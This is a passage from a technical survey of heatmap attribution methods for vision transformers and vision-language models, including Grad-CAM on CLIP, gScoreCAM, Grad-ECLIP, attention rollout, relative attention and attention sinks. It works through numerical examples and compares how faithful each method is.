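A vision transformer produces a sequence of tokens instead of a convolutional grid, but the tokens can easily be arranged in a grid. In *gScoreCAM* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues applied methods of this family to a CLIP image encoder that cuts the picture into 49 patches. Each layer outputs 50 vectors of length 768, one for each patch and one for the class token. They dropped the class token, arranged the other 49 vectors in a 7 by 7 grid and treated the 768 entries as channels. The Grad-CAM formula then applies as before.

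The choice of layer needs more care, because Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when applied to the patch tokens from the last transformer layer, or block, of CLIP's vision encoder. CLIP uses only the class token from that block's output, so the patch tokens there have a gradient of zero and Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight of zero.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the output of the second-to-last block. Nishankar and colleagues use the normalised tokens at the input to the last block of a classifier that also predicts from the class token alone. The problem does not arise at the layer from which a large vision-language model takes its patch tokens.

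If the code mistakenly includes the class token when it averages the gradient, the weights at the last block are no longer zero, which can hide the problem. Applying those weights to the final patch tokens gives a normal-looking heatmap made from vectors that had no effect on the score. Checking that the gradient is non-zero at the patch positions catches this mistake.

Transformer activations can also be negative, whereas those in the convolutional version of CLIP that Chen and colleagues studied could not, because they had already passed through ReLU. This weakens the original justification for Grad-CAM's formula, since a positive contribution to the heatmap does not necessarily mean that a detected feature raised the score. For example, a weight of −0.3 multiplied by an activation of −0.9 adds 0.27 to the heatmap.

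Grad-CAM can run on vision transformers, but code written for a convolutional network needs changes. Chen and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues both ran CAM methods on vision transformers after rearranging the tokens. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM located objects well on most transformers but failed on those with linear attention. Some papers still rule the method out. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) write that Grad-CAM "cannot work" on the vision transformers in vision-language models, citing the different architecture and the division into patches, though they then allow that its ideas can be adapted. The strong version of their claim is wrong, but the resulting heatmaps may still not be faithful. On CLIP, the evidence for faithfulness is poor enough that researchers have proposed replacements.

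### gScoreCAM: testing the channels

Chen and colleagues began with the convolutional version of CLIP, where Grad-CAM's weights were often unhelpful. About 47% of the weights were negative, and the heatmap before ReLU, averaged across 4,000 samples, was negative everywhere. Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient weights with measurements of how CLIP responds to masked images.

An earlier method, ScoreCAM, weights every channel by a score. It stretches each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a mask so that the parts where the channel is active remain visible, and runs the masked image through the model to get the score. The CLIP model has 3,072 channels in its last layer, so a single heatmap takes 3,073 forward passes. gScoreCAM uses the gradient only to choose the 300 channels with the largest average gradient, then weights those channels by their scores.

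The main test was to draw a box around the object named in the prompt. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, a box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the human-drawn box was at least 0.5. On PartImageNet, the target was a part of an object, such as a bird's wing.

| Method | Correct boxes, COCO | Correct boxes, PartImageNet | Seconds per heatmap |
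|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11.59% | 10.91% | 0.21 |
| ScoreCAM | 20.43% | 15.76% | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | 20.83% | 16.34% | 7.40 |

gScoreCAM nearly doubled Grad-CAM's accuracy on COCO but took about 35 times as long. Most of the improvement seems to come from the masked-image scores. When Chen and colleagues picked the 300 channels at random, accuracy on COCO was still 18.55%, so choosing them by gradient added only about two percentage points.

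On ImageNet-v2, where most pictures show one central object, gScoreCAM scored 56.61% on a related measure and Grad-CAM scored 38.90%. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed blob in the middle of the picture reached 52.5%, so the COCO results are more informative. All these scores measure plausibility, so a method could improve them by outlining objects more neatly without showing more accurately what CLIP uses.

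One example from Chen and colleagues concerns specificity. CLIP classifies a photograph of an apple as a Granny Smith with a probability of 85.6%. When a paper label reading "iPod" is attached to the apple, that probability falls to 0.1%, and the probability of "iPod" is 99.7%. They report that gScoreCAM still separates the apple from the label when given the corresponding prompts. They conclude that CLIP can distinguish the two and that the error arises because the task requires a single class for a picture containing several things. The heatmaps are compatible with that account, but they don't explain why the written word affects the classification more than the apple does.

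gScoreCAM's benefits did not carry over to the transformer version of CLIP. It got 12.73% of the COCO boxes right, about the same as the 12.82% for an existing method that combines attention with gradients. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the running time and the need to choose the number of channels.

### Grad-ECLIP: following the class token

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, designed their method around the way CLIP's transformer forms its image vector. In the last block, the attention output for the class token is a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on patch $i$. Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the similarity score $s$ with respect to $o$ and gives each patch the value

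$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\right),$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the patch's position. Because $o$ is a single vector, there is no gradient to average over positions. The method also uses the value vectors that the class token receives, whereas Grad-CAM uses the patch tokens from which the block computes them.

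Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to "loosened" weights, which are the raw comparison scores between the class token's query and the patches' keys, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attention weight $a_i$ would be the natural choice, and the sum inside ReLU, added up over all patches, would then equal a linear approximation of this layer's contribution to the score. But they found that the attention weights were extremely sparse in CLIP, with nearly all the attention on a few patches.

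This change can alter which patch scores highest. Suppose the comparison scores for the dog, cat, grass and sky are 4, 2, 0 and 0, after any division by the key length. Softmax gives weights of about 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, while the loosened weights are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. For the caption "a black cat", suppose the sum over channels is 0.1 at the dog patch and 0.6 at the cat patch. With softmax, the dog patch gets 0.085 and the cat patch 0.069. With the loosened weights, they get 0.1 and 0.3. The second heatmap is more plausible, but the first uses the weights the model actually applied when combining the patches.

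Deletion and insertion tests are therefore important for this method, and their results favour it. Zhao and colleagues removed or added 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 steps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and recorded how often CLIP picked the right class. The results below use the correct class name as the caption.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
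|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| Grad-ECLIP without position weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

Most of the gain over Grad-CAM remains when $\lambda_i$ is 1 for every patch, so it comes mainly from the value vectors and the new gradient. Grad-CAM's negative total doesn't mean it did worse than chance, because the test stops at half the image, and a random order would also tend to keep accuracy high during deletion and low during insertion. The gap between the methods persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched images with full COCO captions. When the task was to find the image matching a caption, Grad-CAM's total was −0.069 and Grad-ECLIP's was 0.033.

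The location scores differed even more. On 12,419 images with exact object outlines, the brightest point lay on the object in 18% of cases for Grad-CAM and 89% for Grad-ECLIP. The share of the heatmap's total value inside the outline was 0.32 for Grad-CAM and 0.60 for Grad-ECLIP. Nishankar and colleagues measured a share of 0.56 for Grad-CAM on a transformer classifier of the same size, so the method doesn't always do this badly on transformers. The weakness may come from CLIP's patch tokens or from the exact point where each group applied the method.

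Grad-ECLIP took little more time than Grad-CAM, at 0.0165 seconds per image compared with 0.0114 on the same graphics card. Combining heatmaps from more layers made the results worse, so Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images. They also show heatmaps for verbs. On a skiing photograph, the heatmap for "holding" highlights a person's hands, and the one for "standing" highlights the legs and some sticks in the snow.

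Zhao and colleagues compute the attention for their heatmaps with a single head, although CLIP's attention layers have several, and this weakens the case for faithfulness. With the original heads, the heatmap highlights some of the surroundings along with the object. The single-head version looks cleaner, but the unmodified model may use those surroundings. The paper's deletion tests suggest that the single-head heatmaps still track CLIP's output better than the alternatives do.

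Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because everyone did the questions without heatmaps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The p-value of 0.032 also comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.07.

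Beyond CLIP, Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to an ordinary transformer classifier and to BLIP, another image-text model, but they say it does not directly apply to ALBEF. Their derivation assumes a roughly linear path from the last attention output to the final image vector, and ALBEF's fused layers come between the two.

### Semantic leakage

A heatmap can also highlight part of an image when the object in the prompt is absent. Given a picture of a dog and the word "cat", Grad-CAM on CLIP may highlight the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues call this semantic leakage and attribute it to the overlap between text vectors (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026).

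Their argument uses the fact that CLIP's Grad-CAM weights are linear in the text vector. Let $t_A$ be the vector for an object in the picture and $t_B$ the vector for an absent one, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The second vector splits into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it, $t_B = \cos\theta\, t_A + t_{B\perp A}$. Before ReLU, the heatmap splits in the same way:

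$$V_B = \cos\theta\, V_A + V_{B\perp A}.$$

The first term, which Bilgiç and colleagues call a ghost signal, is a weaker copy of the heatmap for the object that is present. It disappears only if the two text vectors are at right angles. They found no such pair among the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, where the average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10.

The ghost term follows from the equation, but the other term can cancel it. If "dog" and "sheep" have a cosine of 0.6 and the dog patch has a value of 0.5 for "dog", the ghost contributes 0.3 to that patch's value for "sheep". A second term of −0.4 would bring the total to −0.1, and ReLU would leave the patch dark. In their measurements, the similarity between two words only moderately predicted how much the heatmap for the absent object lit up. The correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.35, the highest of the five methods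 they tested. Similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in a linear fit, far from the direct control they describe.

Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes the part of the prompt's vector that it shares with related concepts before computing the heatmap. The user lists these concepts, such as lookalikes and things that often appear in the same scenes. An algorithm repeatedly picks the concept closest to what remains of the prompt's vector and subtracts everything that the chosen concepts can account for. For example, in two dimensions, if the prompt "sheep" is at (0.6, 0.8) and the listed concept "dog" is at (1, 0), subtracting the dog direction leaves (0, 0.8), which the method rescales to (0, 1).

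Bilgiç and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images with exact outlines, using one prompt for the object in the picture and one for an absent object. They pooled the pixels of both heatmaps and measured how reliably pixels on the object under the correct prompt scored higher than all the others. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With a list of concepts written by a language model, Grad-CAM's score rose from 65.39 to 71.82 on CLIP and from 67.07 to 73.01 on SigLIP, a similar dual encoder.

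The improvement came from overlap with the outline rising more for correct prompts than for prompts naming absent objects. On CLIP, the average overlap rose by 6.75 points for correct prompts and 0.40 for absent objects. On SigLIP, the rises were 4.57 and 2.43 points. When the list consisted of ImageNet class names, the overlap for absent objects fell by 1.11 points on CLIP and 2.41 on SigLIP. The choice of list therefore affects whether the method suppresses heatmaps for absent objects or mainly sharpens the correct ones. Bilgiç and colleagues had also chosen their settings, on 20 sample images, to widen the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

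In a separate study, 200 participants looked at heatmaps and named the class they thought the model was focusing on. They were right more often, and more confident, with the projection than without it. This shows that the projection made the heatmaps easier to read, which is evidence of plausibility.

Leakage may not be an error in the heatmap. The same algebra applies to CLIP's score, so a dog in the picture can raise the similarity to "sheep", and a faithful heatmap for "sheep" should then highlight the dog. Replacing the text vector changes the target score, so the new heatmap explains only the part of "sheep" that the listed concepts don't share. This helps explain why CLIP scores "sheep" above "dog", but not the original similarity. A deletion test can show whether the highlight is an error for a given image. If removing the dog lowers the original "sheep" score, the highlight was correct.

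The derivation does not extend directly to large vision-language models, because the log-probability of a word is not linear in a text vector. To test whether their heatmaps have a similar problem, one could ask such a model about an absent object and repeat the deletion test.

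## Attribution from attention weights

Attention-based attribution makes a heatmap from attention weights alone, without gradients. Kibria and colleagues found that it was the most common kind of explanation in research on multimodal attention models from 2020 to early 2024. The weights already resemble a heatmap, with one positive number per patch. The simplest version displays the raw weights of one head or layer. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers, and relative attention compares the weights the model produces for the actual question with those it produces for a generic instruction.

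### Raw weights

A raw attention map requires a choice of layer, head and row. Each row contains the weights that one token gives to the others. In a vision encoder with a class token, the class token's row is the obvious choice. In a large vision-language model, the corresponding row belongs to the last token before the answer, since the model predicts the first word of the answer from that token's output. If that word is "brown", its own row comes too late, because the model is by then computing the next word.

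If $t$ is the chosen position and $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to patch $i$, the average over $H$ heads is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,i}.$$

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide how much the heads differ. If one head gives the dog 0.9 and the cat 0.1 and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that large vision-language models have both useful heads, which concentrate on the object named in the question, and useless ones, which scatter their weight over the image. Displaying only the head with the most sensible-looking map does not solve this, because it selects for plausibility.

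Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because tokens mix information from the first layer on. A large weight on the dog patch's token in a deep layer does not necessarily mean that the patch itself contributed much information.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), traces attention weights back to the original patches. It treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one token to another. It then multiplies the layers' attention matrices, which is the same as multiplying the weights along each path through the layers and adding up the results.

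They also account for the residual connection, which adds the attention output to the vector the token already had. To represent this, they average each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token gives all its weight to itself. With $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ for the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, rollout through $L$ layers is

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

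The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$, without its first entry. The simplified example below uses invented weights for two layers and three tokens (class token, dog and cat).

| Row | Raw weights on class, dog, cat | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Layer 1, dog | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Layer 1, cat | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |
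| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The dog gets 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.355. The cat gets 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.285. The dog's weight is three times the cat's in the last layer alone, but only about 1.25 times the cat's under rollout.

Some of this flattening is correct, because the dog token attends half to the cat token in layer 1, so part of what the class token later receives from the dog token came from the cat patch. But the flattening also makes the ranking fragile. If a second copy of layer 1 is added below the first, the cat scores higher than the dog, 0.417 to 0.367, even though the class token's attention in the final layer is unchanged and still favors the dog token. Real encoders often have 12 or more layers, and as more layers are multiplied together, the rows of the product tend to become more alike. The heatmap then loses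 specificity as well as contrast, because it depends less on which tokens the class token attends to in the final layer.

The equal split between attention and the identity is also an assumption. Without the identity matrix, the example gives the cat 0.54 and the dog 0.42, so this choice decides which patch ranks first. In a real layer, the balance depends on the sizes of the vectors being added, which rollout doesn't measure. Rollout also leaves out the processing each layer applies to tokens after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for propagation as rollout defines it, not for the exact changes in the model's hidden states.

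Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and recorded the effect on the prediction. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared on a larger pretrained sentiment model, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

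*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout follows a transformer's forward pass more closely than Grad-CAM does, because attention matrices govern how information reaches the class token. It also acknowledges that rollout estimates a patch's contribution to that token regardless of which class scores highest. Rollout could therefore trace the flow of information faithfully without showing which parts of that information raised the score for a class such as "dog".

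In large vision-language models, rollout also has a bias toward early tokens, because the language model is causal and early tokens have more chances to pass information on. Suppose two patches are followed by one answer token, and every token spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it. After two layers, rollout from the answer token gives the first patch 0.319 and the second 0.236, although no layer favored either patch. Abnar and Zuidema predicted this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

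The distortion can also appear at the other end of the image. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes an explanation method based on altering attention, tested rollout on a generative multimodal model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches. The paper tentatively attributes them to the same restriction on attention. Rollout's average precision in locating objects was 43.6, against 65.5 for the paper's own method.

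### Relative attention

Some patches get large weights whatever the question is. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, correct for this by running the model twice on the same image $x$, once with the question $q$ and once with the instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}.$$

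Here $A$ contains the attention weights from the token at which the answer starts, averaged over heads. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token corresponds to one patch, so these weights already form a map. InstructBLIP first condenses the patches into a fixed set of tokens, so Zhang and colleagues multiply $A$ by the attention weights from those tokens to the patches.

For the question "What colour is the dog?", suppose the weights are as follows, with the remaining half of the attention going to text.

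| | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under the question | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Weights under the generic instruction | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Relative attention | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sky has the largest raw weight, but the dog has the largest relative weight. Because the method removes whatever the two runs have in common, it should be more specific to the question than raw attention. It still can't distinguish "brown" from "black" as answers to the same question, because neither run uses a target score.

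Division can exaggerate small weights. If a grass patch's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.004, its relative attention is 4, twice the dog's, although its actual weight is only a thirtieth of the dog's. Division can also hide a relevant object, because the generic instruction isn't neutral. If a picture has one prominent dog, describing it may require as much attention to the dog as answering the question does, and the dog's ratio will then be close to 1 even if the answer depends on it.

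### Why a weight is not a contribution

The main argument against all these maps is that a patch's effect on the answer depends on its value vector and the later layers as well as its attention weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that one layer's output goes straight into the scores for "brown" and "black". Three patches have the invented values below.

| | Dog | Cat | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
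| Length of the value vector | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Weight × length | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to "brown" | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.025 |
| Contribution to "black" | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

The sky has the largest weight but contributes almost nothing, because its vector is short. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length corrects for this. But the cat patch still gets a positive value for "brown" when it actually lowers that score, because a length contains no information about direction. The weights and lengths are also the same for both words, although the contributions differ. The last two rows require a target score.

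Very different attention weights can also produce the same output. If the dog and grass tokens carry the same value vector $v$, then $0.9v + 0.1v$ and $0.1v + 0.9v$ are both $v$. One attention map would highlight the dog and the other the grass, even though the prediction is the same.

### Is attention explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how often such things happen in trained text models. Most of their models used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about other words. A single attention layer then weighted these vectors to make a prediction.

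Jain and Wallace first used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Average correlations with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. In simpler models that encoded each word separately, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlations differ because the other models mix information between words before the attention layer. Transformers mix information between patch tokens in a similar way, so the same concern applies to image heatmaps.

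They then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction, by no more than 0.01 in text classification. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was effectively the same. Such alternatives were common, though there were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words were strong evidence for the diagnosis.

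Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternatives separately for each text. This left a great deal of freedom, because a film review in their data averages 179 tokens and many weightings of them give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

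"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether attention was needed at all. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight hardly reduced performance, so these datasets were poor test cases. The next experiment showed that complete models could be trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, but this was harder than changing the weights one text at a time.

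The strongest evidence for attention came from transferring the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.404 when all words had equal weight, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.753 with weights from the original LSTM. With weights from the imitating model, it was only 0.503. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered for the task, and more of it than the imitating model's weights did.

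That is evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. The words that help a second model predict diabetes may not be the ones the first model's output depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention. They consider attention more defensible as a source of plausible explanations.

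*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful importance values when other methods exist for that purpose. Attention may also fail at the more modest aim of helping users. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) restricted a human study to tasks where attention agreed well with importance measures, and still concluded that attention did not work as an explanation for building trust and reliance.

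### The faithfulness violation test

Most of the arguments so far come from work on text, but Liu and colleagues, whose sign check was discussed under faithfulness, included visual question answering among their six tasks. They check the sign of the part with the largest absolute value and call a wrong sign a violation. Raw attention is always positive, so it fails this check whenever removing the most attended part makes the model more confident in its original answer.

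The results below are averages for transformer-based models. Fewer violations and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Raw attention was barely better than random at avoiding violations, but its comprehensiveness was nearly five times as high as random's. It therefore contained some information about which parts mattered, but almost none about whether the most attended part helped or hurt the answer, so reading a bright patch as evidence for the answer will often be wrong.

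The missing sign explains only some of the failures. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%. Adding only the gradient's sign lowered it to 27%. Multiplying by only the gradient's size lowered it to 25%, presumably because a different part of the image then ranked first. Using the full gradient lowered it to 6%.

The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, and examines only the top-ranked part, so a method can pass even if the rest of its heatmap is in the wrong order. A high violation rate is therefore good evidence against treating attention as signed evidence, but a low rate is only weak evidence that the whole map is right. The visual models tested also predate current large vision-language models, whose attention was later found to have a separate problem.

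### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives large attention weights even though it contains little relevant information. A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when none are useful to the head. In language models, sinks are often punctuation marks or the token that marks the start of the text.

Kang and colleagues found attention sinks among the image tokens of large vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5, the same few patches received high weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most sinks lay in the background, so an ordinary attention map can show bright spots on a wall or in the sky for every question about an image.

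These tokens have extreme values at a few fixed positions in their vectors. For a token vector $x$ with $D$ entries, Kang and colleagues compute

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d\in\mathcal D}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}},$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of positions with extreme values. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, these are positions 1415 and 2533, the same as for the start-of-text token in the language model from which it was built. They classify a token as a sink when $\phi(x)$ is at least 20, which means that one of these entries is at least 20 times the vector's typical size.

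To test whether the sinks mattered, they blocked text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced it significantly. They also measured the length of the vector that each image token added to the text tokens, after multiplication by its attention weight, and found that sinks added much shorter vectors than other image tokens did. This is the short-vector problem from the example above, observed in a real model.

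Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers use certain tokens as registers to collect information about the whole image. Removing a register could affect the answer even though its position in the image is meaningless. Kang and colleagues blocked only the direct route from sinks to text, so their experiment doesn't rule out an indirect effect through other image tokens. Whether or not such a token affects the answer, a bright spot there doesn't show that the model used that part of the photograph.

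As a remedy, Kang and colleagues propose visual attention redistribution, which changes the model's attention weights as it runs. It selects heads that give enough attention to the image and direct most of it to patches other than sinks. In those heads, it moves 60% of the attention on sinks to the other patches in proportion to their existing weights. In the four-patch example, if the sky is the only sink, it loses 0.18 of its 0.30. The dog then rises from 0.12 to 0.228, and the cat and the grass each rise from 0.04 to 0.076.

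On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, another visual question-answering test. Some other gains were negligible. The heads had to be selected because redistributing attention in all of them left the model unable to produce answers.

Redistributing attention improves the model more than the explanation, because the new heatmap describes a modified model that may give a different answer. To explain the original answer, it is better to leave the model unchanged and remove the sinks from the displayed map. Relative attention can also reduce the effect of sinks, since a sink with similar weights under both prompts gets a ratio near 1. Neither correction ties the map to a particular output score or shows whether a region raised or lowered that score.

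### Attending to the right region and answering wrongly

Zhang and colleagues used relative attention to test whether models fail on small details because they attend to the wrong place. Their questions came from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, with boxes marking the text that contains each answer. For each question, they divided the total relative attention inside the correct box by the average total for all boxes of the same size in the image. A ratio above 1 means that the correct region received more relative attention than the average region of that size.

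In LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and two other models, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers and similarly high for right and wrong answers. In one example, a model answered "ama" when the word in the picture was "moma", which is easier to explain as misreading the right word than as missing it.

The models' performance on enlarged regions supports this account. When the answer filled less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70% when Zhang and colleagues also gave it an enlarged crop of the correct region. They then used relative attention to choose the crop automatically, which raised accuracy on all of TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.5% to 45.4% for InstructBLIP. For the gains to be this large, the maps must often have highlighted useful regions.

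It is less clear how specific they were to each question. Every TextVQA question is about text in the image, while the generic instruction is to give an overall description. If a photograph contains a single sign, a general shift of attention towards text would produce a high ratio for any question about that sign. A stronger test would use photographs with several pieces of text and a different question about each.

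Because the ratios are similar for right and wrong answers, high attention on the relevant region does not indicate whether the answer is correct. It also does not show that the answer depended on that region. Adding an enlarged crop shows that the model can use information in the region when it is easier to see, but not that the original answer used it.

When a model attends to the right sign but gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the sign or guessed from the wording of the question. The attention map can look identical in both cases. Covering the sign and measuring the probability of the original wrong answer would help to distinguish them. If the probability falls, and covering an equally large area elsewhere has little effect, the model probably used the sign and misread it. If the probability stays the same, the attention had little to do with the answer.

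## Attribution at fused layers

Fused-layer attribution computes a heatmap from a layer where image and text have already mixed, using either activations or attention weights combined with gradients. The versions that use gradients tie the heatmap to a particular answer, which raw cross-attention does not.

### Cross-attention times its gradient

Li and colleagues used the simplest form with ALBEF. It multiplies the cross-attention weight from a word to a patch by the positive part of that weight's gradient, then averages over heads. For word $j$, patch $i$, head $h$ and target score $y$,

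$$E_{ji} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h_{ji}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\right).$$

Suppose the question is "What colour is the dog?" and the target is the log-probability of "brown". The table gives invented values for the word "dog" in a layer with two heads.

| | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head 1: gradient | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
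| Head 2: attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head 2: gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw attention, averaged | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Attention × positive gradient, averaged | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raw attention peaks on the sky because of head 2. Small changes to head 2's weights don't affect the score, so that head contributes nothing to the weighted map. Only the dog patch remains. Head 1 gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which averaging across heads halves to 0.15.

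The gradient also contains the information about value vectors that raw attention leaves out. A head's output for word $j$ is $o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}v_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_j}\cdot v_i .$$

This is large and positive when the patch's value vector is long and points in a direction that raises the score, so an attention sink with a short value vector tends to get a low value. If the target changes to "black" and the gradients in head 1 become −0.4 for the dog and 0.2 for the cat, the map becomes (0, 0.01, 0, 0).

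The formula has two less obvious problems. The first is that it removes negative values from each head separately. If one head contributes 0.3 at a patch and another contributes −0.3, their effects cancel, but the map still shows 0.15.

The second arises because the gradient treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, but softmax forces the weights to sum to 1. Suppose all four gradients in head 2 were 0.5 instead of 0. Small shifts of attention between patches in that head would still leave the score unchanged, because every patch has the same gradient. But the map would become (0.175, 0.025, 0.025, 0.175), which rates the sky as highly as the dog. The weighted map can therefore come to resemble raw attention when the value vectors share a large common component.

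For a whole phrase, Li and colleagues average ALBEF's map over all the text tokens as well as the heads. They also show maps for single words, which can separate the evidence for an object from the evidence for its colour or position. The average is less specific because it gives words such as "with" the same weight as "dog".

### Chefer's propagation rules

A map from one layer can miss information that reached the answer indirectly. Suppose that in an early layer the word "dog" draws on the dog patch with a weighted value of 0.15. In a later layer, the position that predicts the answer draws on the word "dog" with a value of 0.3 and on the sky patch with a value of 0.02. A heatmap from the later layer alone highlights the sky. Multiplying the values along the path through the word gives the dog patch 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, more than twice the sky patch's value.

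Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed rules for following such routes through a whole model. For each layer, they compute a matrix $\bar A$ of attention times positive gradient, averaged over heads as above. They then keep a running record of how much each token depends on every other token. $R^{tt}$ covers dependence among text tokens, $R^{ii}$ covers dependence among image tokens, $R^{ti}$ covers how much text tokens depend on image tokens, and $R^{it}$ covers the reverse.

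At the start, each token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ are identity matrices and the other two matrices contain only zeros. The method then goes through the layers from input to output. In the rules below, $s$ is the kind of input whose tokens the layer updates, and $q$ is the other kind.

For self-attention among the tokens of $s$, the rules are

$$R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{ss},\qquad R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar A R^{sq}.$$

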